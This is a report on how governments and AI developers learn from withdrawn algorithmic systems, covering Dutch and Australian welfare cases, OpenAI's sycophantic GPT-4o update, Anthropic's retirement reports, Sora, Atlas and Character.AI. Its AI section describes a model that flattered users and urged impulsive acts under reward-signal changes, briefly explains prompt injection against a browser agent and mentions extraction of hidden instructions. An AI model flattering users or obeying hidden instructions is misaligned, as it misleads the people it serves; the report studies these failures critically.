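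The service may have thought that AI scandals did not concern it. It told the inspectors that OxRec was not an AI system because the tool did not continuously learn. The inspectors replied that EU law does not require this, and classed OxRec as a high-risk AI system. The line between statistics and AI is still open to debate, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues) uses the inspectors' report to explore it from a legal perspective. But the risk of discrimination does not depend on whether a tool counts as AI, and an office that thinks it is using a questionnaire and a formula may never see a warning labelled "AI".

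The inspectors cited the childcare benefits and student-finance scandals as reasons for their first investigation of algorithms, which supports the more favourable view. They found the errors by reading code, without waiting for a lawsuit or newspaper exposé. The service began repairs in July 2025, as soon as it heard the first findings, and that autumn corrected the swapped formulas, which nobody had noticed in seven years. The earlier scandals were about discrimination, and inspectors checking only for bias would probably have missed the swap. These inspectors found it with a broader checklist that included whether the software worked as intended.

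All four systems were in use before the SyRI ruling, so the probation case shows that the government was slow to check its existing systems for mistakes. It does not show that officials were still introducing similar systems after the scandals.

Both views are partly right because they concern different institutions. The inspectorate learned from other agencies' failures and changed its routines. The probation service did not change its routines, even after a specific public warning about its own tool. The inspectorate was also slow, starting its investigation four years after the cabinet resigned. OxRec stayed in use for about seven months after the first findings, which at the usual rate meant some 25,000 more assessments, although the probation service corrected the worst error during that time.

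### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of whether officials had learned from the scandals, because the city designed it with them in mind. The welfare department built the system to pick out benefit applications that needed a closer look. The city says it trained the model on past applications, with 15 pieces of data on each. An employee then examined the applications that the model selected. According to the newspaper Trouw, in a translation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city wanted to avoid repeating earlier disasters and to protect vulnerable applicants, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

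Amsterdam found ethnic bias in early tests of its welfare fraud model and adjusted the model to remove it. The city hired consultants, worked with academics and chose a type of model that people could interpret. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Most other authorities had done much less. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, notes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

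Amsterdam then piloted the model on real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers, so the city ended the project. It could reach that conclusion because it had compared the model with its own staff and checked the results for different groups. The DWP, for example, has never publicly reported doing this for its abandoned prototypes.

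No inquiry followed, so there were no formal recommendations. But journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw asked for the records, and the city gave them several versions of the model and data on the model's assessments of real applicants, which they used to analyse the system themselves. A reader who found only the city's entry in the public register would get the wrong idea of both the outcome and the evidence. The entry describes a pilot that has yet to finish, after which the city will decide whether the new approach is better, and reports that the model showed little bias on almost all sensitive characteristics.

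### What others can reuse

Each examination answers a different question for an agency that is considering a similar system.

| Question | Useful source | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Can a carefully designed model select benefit claims fairly? | Smart Check's model versions and pilot data | Test its own design against the same problems before buying anything |
| Is our software using the formula we think it is? | The inspectors' check of OxRec's code | Work out a few cases by hand and compare the results |
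| Who must tell ministers that a scheme may be unlawful? | The Robodebt recommendations | Copy the rules on draft advice and Cabinet proposals |
| How much must we disclose about a fraud system? | The SyRI ruling | Ask lawyers whether outsiders could monitor it |

Smart Check is the most useful source for a technical team because it includes both a negative result and the data behind it. The result suggests that removing bias in early tests does not guarantee fair results on new applicants. Smart Check was only one model in one city, and a different design might have worked, but other teams can study where this model went wrong.

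The probation inspection suggests an even easier check. Because OxRec's formulas are public, one employee in 2018 could have used a spreadsheet to calculate an imaginary prisoner's risk and compared it with the software's answer. The results would have differed. Repeating this for someone outside prison would probably have revealed the swap in an afternoon.

The royal commission's lessons are more useful to lawyers, senior managers and ministers than to model designers, who can learn little from them. The arithmetic behind Robodebt was simple, and its flaw was obvious to anyone who tried an example. Income averaging survived because officials concealed or ignored advice about it, a problem that model testing would not have solved.

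### The strengths and limits of inquiries

An inquiry with legal powers can obtain information that officials would not volunteer. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt relied on departments to answer honestly, and one official gave a misleading answer. The royal commission could demand documents and question witnesses in public, so it could compare what officials had said with what they had written. Commissioner Holmes recommended giving the Ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information and legally requiring officials to assist its investigations. As of November 2024, neither change was complete.

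Inquiries also hear from victims, who know things that the files don't contain. People pursued for debts under Robodebt gave evidence to the commission, as did relatives of people who had died by suicide. Several recommendations concern vulnerable claimants. Services Australia could mark a person's file to show that they were vulnerable, but the mark could expire automatically, and Holmes wanted staff to contact the person before removing it. Analysts doing a statistical evaluation of the debt calculations would have had no reason to look at that feature.

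The worst drawback is delay. The commission reported eight years after Robodebt began and more than three years after the court ruling. The chapter on possible wrongdoing by individuals stayed sealed for almost two and a half years more, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. In September 2026, Parliament was still passing a law on settlement payments to victims, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on the legislation-tracking site OPAX. By the time an inquiry reports, many officials who needed its lessons have left, and their successors may have already bought the next system.

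Inquiries are also rare, because they are expensive and governments usually choose whether to hold them. Only 12 of the 61 cancelled systems that the Data Justice Lab collected had faced a critical official review of any kind. The systems that get a full inquiry are the most harmful, so the lessons tend to be about illegality and cover-ups, while ordinary problems such as bad data get little attention.

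Blame also makes candour harder. SBS reported that a taskforce found two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct over Robodebt. The findings were fair to the victims, and fear of similar findings may deter other officials from ignoring legal advice. But officials might also conclude that it is safer not to ask for advice in writing. This is one reason for departments to record every decision to leave advice unfinished, as Holmes recommended, because a missing record would then be suspicious.

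Finally, recommendations lapse when nobody checks on them. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted 68 public inquiries in the UK between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six, or 9%. Governments may still have carried out many recommendations that no committee checked. Robodebt has been followed up well. The government published the status of each recommendation, and auditors and journalists have compared its claims with what happened. Even so, only half of the recommendations were complete after 16 months, and the rules on automated decisions are still missing after three years.

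The Dutch inspectors tried to prevent this by asking for a progress report every six months. In its February 2026 reply, the government said it expected to inform parliament in the autumn. The delay is small, but a set date makes such delays easier to notice.

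## What AI developers publish about withdrawn models and products

AI companies usually decide for themselves how much to explain about the models and products they withdraw, because no body with a royal commission's power to demand files examines most of them. OpenAI has published a detailed account of one testing failure but closed two other products with little more than a farewell message.

### The update that flattered users

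On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. On Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew that version of the model but did not abandon ChatGPT.

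The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin". A few days later OpenAI published a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The second statement explains how OpenAI trains an update. The model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

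A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.8 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still scores 1.2 points higher with any one change and 0.4 points higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, which a team that tested each change separately would have missed.

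OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard tests of behaviour looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, as one would expect if people enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback over the experts' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

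OpenAI already had a written rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly went against the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the Spec was OpenAI's espoused theory, while its theory-in-use, the rule it acted on, was that a model users liked was ready to release.

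OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and list known limitations when announcing even small updates.

OpenAI has since kept at least its promise about testing. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with that model in August 2025, gave sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI also reported that sycophantic replies in actual use had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. That October, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

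These figures are good evidence that OpenAI changed a routine, but weaker evidence that it solved the problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 partly on scores for sycophancy, so the model may have improved more on the kind of flattery that OpenAI measured than on other kinds. The promise to block bad releases is harder to check, since the public will probably never hear of a model that OpenAI shelves because testers find it too flattering.

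### Anthropic's retirement reports

OpenAI wrote its account after something had gone wrong. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to write a report whenever it retires a Claude model, whether or not the model failed. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store the report with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said it would keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists.

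Keeping a withdrawn model's weights lets researchers study its failures later. For example, engineers who discover a new fault in 2028 could run a 2025 model to see whether it had the same fault and, if so, which 2025 tests missed it.

Anthropic's interviews with its models are meant to record any preferences the models express about their retirement and about later models, because the company is unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally. It did not promise to act on those preferences. The answers are poor evidence of what went wrong with a model, because a language model cannot look up its own training logs or incident reports and may give a plausible but false explanation. A report meant to teach other developers would have to draw on those logs and reports.

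Anthropic committed to preserving the reports, but not to publishing them. Since then, it has published mostly about one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, this was the first model to go through the full process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes how the company kept the model available to paying customers and gave it a weekly newsletter of essays. Outsiders can therefore still study Opus 3, but it is an exception.

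Anthropic's *Model deprecations* concedes that researchers lose access to other retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones and hopes to make old ones public again at some point. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but thought that much remained to be done, especially on access. Anthropic has preserved the evidence that others would need, and it can currently decide who sees it.

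### Closing notices

OpenAI gave far less explanation for its two product closures in 2026 than for the GPT-4o update. Its Sora app, where people made and shared AI-generated videos, went viral in autumn 2025. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that the app also raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, partly because people could use it to make deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. On 24 March 2026 the Sora team posted a short goodbye that thanked users and promised details later.

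OpenAI was closing its Sora video app because demand for computing power was growing, and the Sora researchers would concentrate on simulating the physical world to help robots, a spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The website and app were to close on 26 April and the interface for software developers on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

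The commercial reason is believable, and nothing public contradicts it. But it leaves out what a company planning a similar app would most want to know, such as how often people tried to make fake videos of real people and how often the safeguards stopped them. The harm can also outlast the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected criticism from civil society groups, including a speaker named Gregory, who argued that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt whatever they saw in their feeds and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

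Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, which could carry out tasks for the user, lasted about nine months. OpenAI announced its closure on 9 July 2026 and gave users about 30 days to save their data. On a help page, OpenAI explained that a browser needs constant security updates and that it did not want people to keep using one without them. It moved the browsing features into a new ChatGPT desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) placed the decision among cuts to side projects as OpenAI competed with Anthropic.

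James Sun of OpenAI thanked Atlas users for teaching the company how AI agents could help people browse. "We are applying these learnings to these new products," Sun wrote, in a post quoted by MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. The British welfare department made almost the same claim about its abandoned prototype A-cubed. The claim is plausible because both products had successors, but neither organisation named a lesson.

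In December 2025, while Atlas was still running, OpenAI described how it was defending the browser against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to trick the AI into obeying them. It admitted that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anyone building a similar browser would learn more from that account than from the closing notice. A search limited to what companies publish when they withdraw a product would therefore understate what they disclose.

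Accounts of why a model was withdrawn can omit part of the developer's explanation, as some have with Stanford University's Alpaca. In March 2023 a Stanford team released this small language model, which it had trained cheaply on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, along with a public demonstration. The team warned at release that Alpaca could spread misinformation, and gave as an example its wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania. The demonstration closed within about a week. Some accounts give the running costs as the official reason, but a spokesperson who talked to The Register mentioned both the costs and inadequate content filters.

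Stanford closed the demonstration but left the training examples and code online. Programmers outside the university soon found wrong answers and other faults in the examples and published a cleaned-up version. They did not need a post-mortem from Stanford because they could inspect the material themselves. Leaving such material online would be far riskier with a powerful model or private conversations.

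### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published a long account of its worst failure, but only after regulators had lost confidence in the company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

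Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. The company then recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a crash, and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators.

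The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had planned to show the video without explaining it, but internet problems seem to have interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive regulators.

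In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to avoid prosecution. The commissioned report had given a milder account. An organisation can commission an honest investigation and still benefit from choosing the investigator, the questions and the publication date.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Outsiders know in detail why a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and how the company mishandled the aftermath, but they have only a few sentences on why the programme ended. The crash may have been decisive, or General Motors might have given up on robotaxis without it.

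### When the developer goes bankrupt

All these companies, or their owners, survived to keep their own records, but Character.AI may not. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and several families sued the company after teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a withdrawal that developers of similar products could learn from.

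Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court filings attribute part of the failure to legal costs, but also describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without them. Bankruptcy forced the company to explain its finances in more detail than OpenAI did when it closed Sora.

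The app is to continue under a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million for the brand, the app and the AI models. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Users' accounts and chat histories would move with the app, except those of under-18s. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

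The dispute over the sale has mostly been about privacy. State attorneys general estimate that the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, and that the company's draft contract included none of them.

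Removing the children's accounts may not remove what the models learned from them. The company has acknowledged training its models on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that a model can retain personal information after its owner deletes the original chats. The states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the commission ordered the weight-loss company WW to delete algorithms built with data from young children.

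Less attention has gone to who keeps the records of what the company learned about safety. These presumably include test results, reports of harmful conversations, and whatever analysis led to the 2025 restrictions on teenagers. The company did not mention them in its announcement of the sale. Character.AI evidently kept some records, because it told its proposed buyer that it had tracked the source of each model's training data and which consents applied, according to the states' filings that Jones describes.

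The new owner would have mixed reasons to study the old failures. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explained that, under the $10 million contract the buyer signed before the auction, Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterwards. The contract also required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Such an order would give the buyer less reason to investigate those conversations, but would also make an honest investigation safer, since the findings could not be used to sue it over them. The terms may have changed in the auction.

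Nobody has an obvious reason to keep the minors' records that stay behind. A bankrupt company usually winds down after selling its assets, and a court can let it dispose of files that nobody will pay to store. Deleting children's intimate conversations with chatbots would protect their privacy but destroy most of the evidence about how those conversations went wrong. That evidence will not come out at trial in the best-known lawsuit, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy, because the case was settled.

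The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, but that role is to advise on privacy. A judge could also ask an independent researcher to analyze the records confidentially, publish statistics that identify nobody, and then delete the chats. The researcher could report, for instance, how often a safety filter intervened when a teenager mentioned suicide. The company might object to the cost, though it would be small compared with bids of more than $50 million.

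### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Character.AI's safety records could disappear, but withdrawn datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train and test models, can persist because their owners cannot take back copies that other people have made. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) identified several datasets that continued to circulate after their creators had withdrawn them.

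Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Microsoft took it down in 2019 after press attention, and told the Financial Times that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes. This administrative explanation gave researchers who already had a copy no reason to stop using it. Others had also built new datasets from the photographs, so someone could be using them without having heard of MS-Celeb-1M. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or either of two similar datasets, and identified such derived datasets and models as a source of ethical problems.

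Luccioni and colleagues recommend that whoever withdraws a dataset publish the reasons, a timetable, a plan for limiting the effects on users, a way to appeal, and rules on who may access it afterwards. They also want a central archive to record each withdrawal, and journals and conferences to check whether papers rely on withdrawn datasets. These checks matter most, because a researcher who already has a copy has no reason to visit the original web page again.

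At least for datasets, lessons that a developer doesn't publish are almost useless. Even if Microsoft had fully understood what was wrong with MS-Celeb-1M, that understanding alone would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded the dataset.

### Do developers need to publish what they learn?

A developer might still argue that it can learn enough from its own models and products without publishing what it finds. It has the logs, the test results and the people who built the system, and it will build the next one. Publishing takes time, may help competitors or attackers, and gives people who are suing the developer material to use against it. OpenAI's sycophancy tests suggest that a company can use a failure to improve its procedures.

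The OpenAI and Cruise cases are a poor argument for secrecy. OpenAI had private warnings from its testers and its written principles before it released the GPT-4o update, but launched it anyway. It changed its tests after users complained in public, and it published a promise that outsiders could hold it to. The company might have made the same changes quietly, but outsiders could not have known. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew that a robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, but what they knew did not reach the regulators.

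Lessons a company keeps private also don't help other developers. Any company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could have made OpenAI's mistake, and after May 2025 they could all read how it happened. Cruise's competitors likewise had the chance to check what their own cars do after a collision. Sora's competitors, however, would have to discover for themselves which safeguards failed.

The table shows how far outsiders can test each developer's account.

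| Case | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Whether new models flatter users, by asking each one the same questions | Whether bad behaviour has ever stopped a release |
| Claude Opus 3 | The model's behaviour, while customers have access | What the preserved report contains |
| Sora | When it closed, and which of its videos still circulate | How often people misused it, and whether that influenced the closure |
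| Atlas | Whether the new products resist known attacks | Which improvements came from Atlas |
| Alpaca | The training examples and code | Whether cost or poor filters mattered more |
| Cruise | The commissioned report, against what prosecutors and regulators found | Why General Motors ended the whole programme |
| Character.AI | Court filings, including the sale contract | What its safety tests found, and who will keep them |

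Outsiders can usually test what a system does, but they can seldom find out why its owner made a decision. They can sometimes recover information the developer did not intend to release. After the GPT-4o rollback, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the change, which let people compare the two. Such extraction depends on luck and on the product still being online, so it would not help anyone study Sora now.

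A developer that says it has learned privately from a failure could support the claim, without revealing much, by publishing the test it added in response and the scores of the withdrawn system and its successor. OpenAI has come close to this for sycophancy. For Atlas, the equivalent would be the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded against the browser when it was discontinued and the share that succeed against the app that replaced it.

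## Whether lessons reach other organisations

Researchers call it vicarious learning when an organisation changes its own rules, routines or records because of another organisation's failure. To do this, it has to know that the failure happened and why, and its own situation must be similar enough for the same cause to matter. If a developer publishes the test it added after a failure, others could copy it, but they may never see it or have any use for it.

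The hypothetical housing agency's fraud score did no better than random checks. A neighbouring agency that hears nothing about this may buy the same product. If it hears only that the housing agency cancelled a score, it may buy a similar one from another vendor. If it hears how the score performed, it knows to compare any score with random checks. A score could still work there if its records are better than the housing agency's.

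### Evidence from drugs, banks and surgery

Drug companies come close to meeting all these conditions. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied what they did with their own drugs in development after a competitor's project failed. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among projects exposed to the news with the change among other projects. In a hypothetical case, companies might normally drop 4% of projects in a given period, then drop 9% of the exposed projects and 5% of the others after the news. The method would attribute the extra four percentage points to the news.

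Krieger found that companies were more than twice as likely to end a project when a competitor's drug for the same market, using the same technology, failed. A competitor's exit also leaves more of the market for everyone else, which is a reason to continue, but the discouraging technical news outweighed it. A company that reacts may be learning the wrong lesson and giving up on a drug that would have worked. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies pay most attention to failures that resemble their own projects.

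Drug companies announce many of their failures because investors expect it, and scientists have an agreed vocabulary for saying that two drugs treat the same disease in the same way. Public agencies that buy AI systems have few of these advantages. There is no such vocabulary for government software. "Fraud detection" could mean a model trained on tax records or a rule about shared phone numbers, and the failure of one is weak evidence that the other will fail.

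Banks are more like public agencies, because many do nearly the same work in different places. In *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, Kim and Miner (2007) examined whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks had failed, or had nearly failed and recovered. Both kinds of experience seemed to help. This is weaker evidence of learning than Krieger's, because after a wave of failures regulators tighten their rules and the surviving banks have fewer competitors. Either change could improve a bank's chances even if its managers learned nothing.

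The result for near-failures is still interesting because a bank that recovers can explain what it changed. OxRec, the Dutch probation service's tool for predicting reoffending, is a comparable case in government. The service paused it and plans to bring it back after repairs. Other agencies could learn what was wrong and whether the repairs worked, but only if they heard about it. Bank failures are public because a regulator closes the bank, whereas a department can drop a tool without telling anyone.

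Individuals may also learn better from other people's failures than from their own. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) analysed ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from those surgeons' successes. One explanation is that people blame their own failures on circumstances and find it easier to see what someone else did wrong. Independent replication would be especially valuable because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which Gino denies, in other papers.

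Surgeons who use the same technology can understand what a colleague was trying to do without a report. The closest equivalent in government is probably two teams that share code or staff, rather than two departments that read each other's websites.

### The UK's attempt to share lessons from pilots

The UK government has tried to help departments learn from one another's AI projects. In March 2024 the National Audit Office reported that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI and that nobody was systematically spreading knowledge about it. When the Public Accounts Committee followed this up in January 2025, officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said they shared knowledge through guidance, case studies, groups of practitioners, and tools whose results they published for others to use. They were also piloting a website called the AI Knowledge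 Hub.

The committee was not satisfied, and in March 2025 it recommended that DSIT create a regular way to collect and share what pilots and their evaluations had found.

The government agreed to the recommendation that June, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), and set a target date of May 2026, but its plan was narrower. DSIT would collect insights from a set of pilots called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, look for the "conditions and common patterns that enable successful scaling", and turn these into guides and case studies. A pattern that successful pilots share may be just as common among abandoned ones, so DSIT would need to study both groups to know which conditions mattered.

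The AI Knowledge Hub opened to users in May 2025. As of September 2026, its stated purpose was "to share what works in practice". Teams can email an account of how they have used AI, and the editors accept material that meets users' needs and "informs, empowers or inspires the use of AI". An account of a failed pilot could meet those criteria, but nobody has to send one, and a team that has just lost its project has little reason to do so.

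Failed pilots are almost absent from the Hub's library of tools. An undated archived copy lists 47 tools and marks only one as retired, a program that moderated reviews on the NHS website, without giving a reason. The welfare department's abandoned prototypes, A-cubed and Aigent, do not appear. Redbox, Caddy and Parlex, which DSIT later said it had closed, are listed as "beta", meaning that teams were still testing them with users. Those labels may have been correct when the copy was saved. If not, a council using the library could have begun planning around a tool that its makers had already dropped.

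In December 2025 DSIT received a parliamentary question about which departmental pilots had succeeded or failed. In his written answer, Ian Murray named none, but said that the Exemplars programme would share what worked and what did not, and mentioned the Hub and a community of practitioners.

The target date passed without a clear public statement that DSIT had done what the committee asked. On 18 May 2026, DSIT's most senior official wrote to the committee about its recommendations. Beyond the Vote's summary of that letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), covers six recommendations, of which DSIT had completed one and postponed five, mostly to the autumn or later. The recommendation on learning from pilots is not among the six, perhaps because DSIT thought it was on schedule.

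A month later GDS published its lessons from the Exemplars. It reported that AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, but that figure does not measure how accurate the summaries were or how much time they saved. It also reported that central support worked best on needs that departments shared, such as evaluation and legal advice. GDS concluded that the government should focus on a smaller number of large projects, because departments were repeating one another's work.

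The government has therefore done part of what the committee wanted. It has gathered lessons from selected pilots and published general lessons, and it has a website where teams can find one another's tools. By late 2026 it had apparently not published a list of pilots with their results, or required departments to report the ones they stopped. Officials may share failures more freely in private, which could be enough for a department with good contacts but would not help a small council that does not know whom to ask.

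Running fewer projects should reduce duplication, but it will also leave fewer experiments to learn from. If ten departments each spend £100,000 on the same pilot and all get the same result, nine of them waste £900,000 in total. If their circumstances differ, the ten results could show where the tool works, which a large project in one department could not.

The Department for Business and Trade's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) says that some early experiments overran because the team had no clear measure of when to stop. The department now uses a template that sets out the smallest meaningful test and what would count as success. The paper also advises teams to ask what makes their use of AI different and whether an existing tool could do most of the job. These lessons are about how to run an experiment, so they should be useful to teams working on almost any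 task.

Advice like this is easy to ignore unless it becomes part of a process teams must go through. GDS already has such a process for reviewing digital spending above set thresholds. According to HM Treasury, GDS now checks whether projects flagged as AI comply with the government's transparency rules. It could also ask whether any department has stopped using a similar tool, and what the applicant will do differently. Departments would then have a reason to look for past failures before spending money.

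### How abandoned systems return

When a lesson does not spread, the same system can come back. Malta appointed a new board for its halted video surveillance programme. A new board may reconsider a project carefully, or it may have no members who remember the objections. PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would occur, stayed in use in other cities after some police departments had dropped it. A police force may have good reasons to buy a system that another force rejected, but only if it knows why the other force rejected it.

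An organisation can also abandon its own software and then buy a product that does the same job. Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic and other sources on why organisations stop developing AI, and one reason they list is that the organisation finds outsourcing cheaper or easier. This is often sensible, since a specialist company may do better if an agency's developers were too few or too inexperienced. But if the agency's data could not support the task, the company's product will probably fail too, because it has to use the same data. The developers may know which problem the agency had, but they rarely write the tender for the new product.

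According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, the government retired Redbox, an assistant that summarised documents for civil servants, because Microsoft packages it had already bought included similar tools. Redbox's developers moved to other government AI projects, where they presumably used some of what they had learned.

The trade department kept its own version of Redbox after the government's Incubator for AI, which had built it, retired the original code in December 2025. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department got Redbox running within a month in 2024 through joint workshops, shared code and a staff secondment with the incubator. The department had spent two years changing its copy by the time the original was retired. It had found general chat less valuable than tools for particular tasks, so it added such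 tools, including one that checks the quality of briefings for ministers.

The incubator and the trade department started with the same code, but only the incubator abandoned Redbox. The department's account favours its own product, and its evidence of benefit includes praise from a single policy adviser. Still, it explains what the department changed and why, which is more than is available for most revived systems. It also shows that close cooperation can pass on practical knowledge quickly, as the research on surgeons would suggest.

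The trade department renamed its version DBT Assist because users expected the central government product. The decision was reasonable, but renaming a system makes its history harder to follow. An official who searched for Geolitica, the new name of PredPol's maker, might not have found earlier criticism of PredPol. A public register would help if it gave each system an identification number that stayed the same when the name changed.

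### Whether vendors learn more than their customers

A vendor can see failures across many customers, so it might learn things that no single agency could. An agency that compares 200 cases handled with a tool and 200 without it cannot reliably detect a fall in errors from 3% to 2%. A vendor that combined trials of this size from 20 customers would have 4,000 cases with the tool and 4,000 without, which is about enough to detect that change.

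However, the combined figure could hide differences between agencies. If errors fell from 3% to 1% at half the agencies and stayed at 3% at the other half, the average would be 2%. The vendor could truthfully advertise a one-third reduction in errors, even though half its customers had gained nothing. To find out why, the vendor would have to compare the agencies' data and working methods.

Vendors often lack the information to compare their models' predictions with outcomes. An agency may keep the records that show whether a prediction came true, and may cancel a contract without explaining why. Epic had sold its sepsis model to several hundred hospitals, but evidently did not correct the model's flaws before independent investigators exposed them.

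Many vendors are also too small to learn much about failed deployments. Beyond the Vote reports that the UK government's purchasing system for AI gives departments access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized businesses. A company with three public customers may know less about failure than the government would if it collected what its departments know. The Public Accounts Committee also heard concerns that a few large technology companies dominate the market. Those companies probably have enough customers to learn from, but they also have the most sales to lose by sharing what they learn.

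A vendor has good reason to improve its product after a customer's deployment fails, but usually not to tell the next customer about the failure. It can choose its references, so even if 12 of its 20 customers have cancelled, it can introduce a buyer to three satisfied ones. An agency could instead ask for a list of every public body that had stopped using the product in the past five years, with a contact at each, and make a false answer grounds for ending the contract. If the vendor objected that its contracts were confidential, the agency could ask the other public bodies directly, but only if it could identify them.

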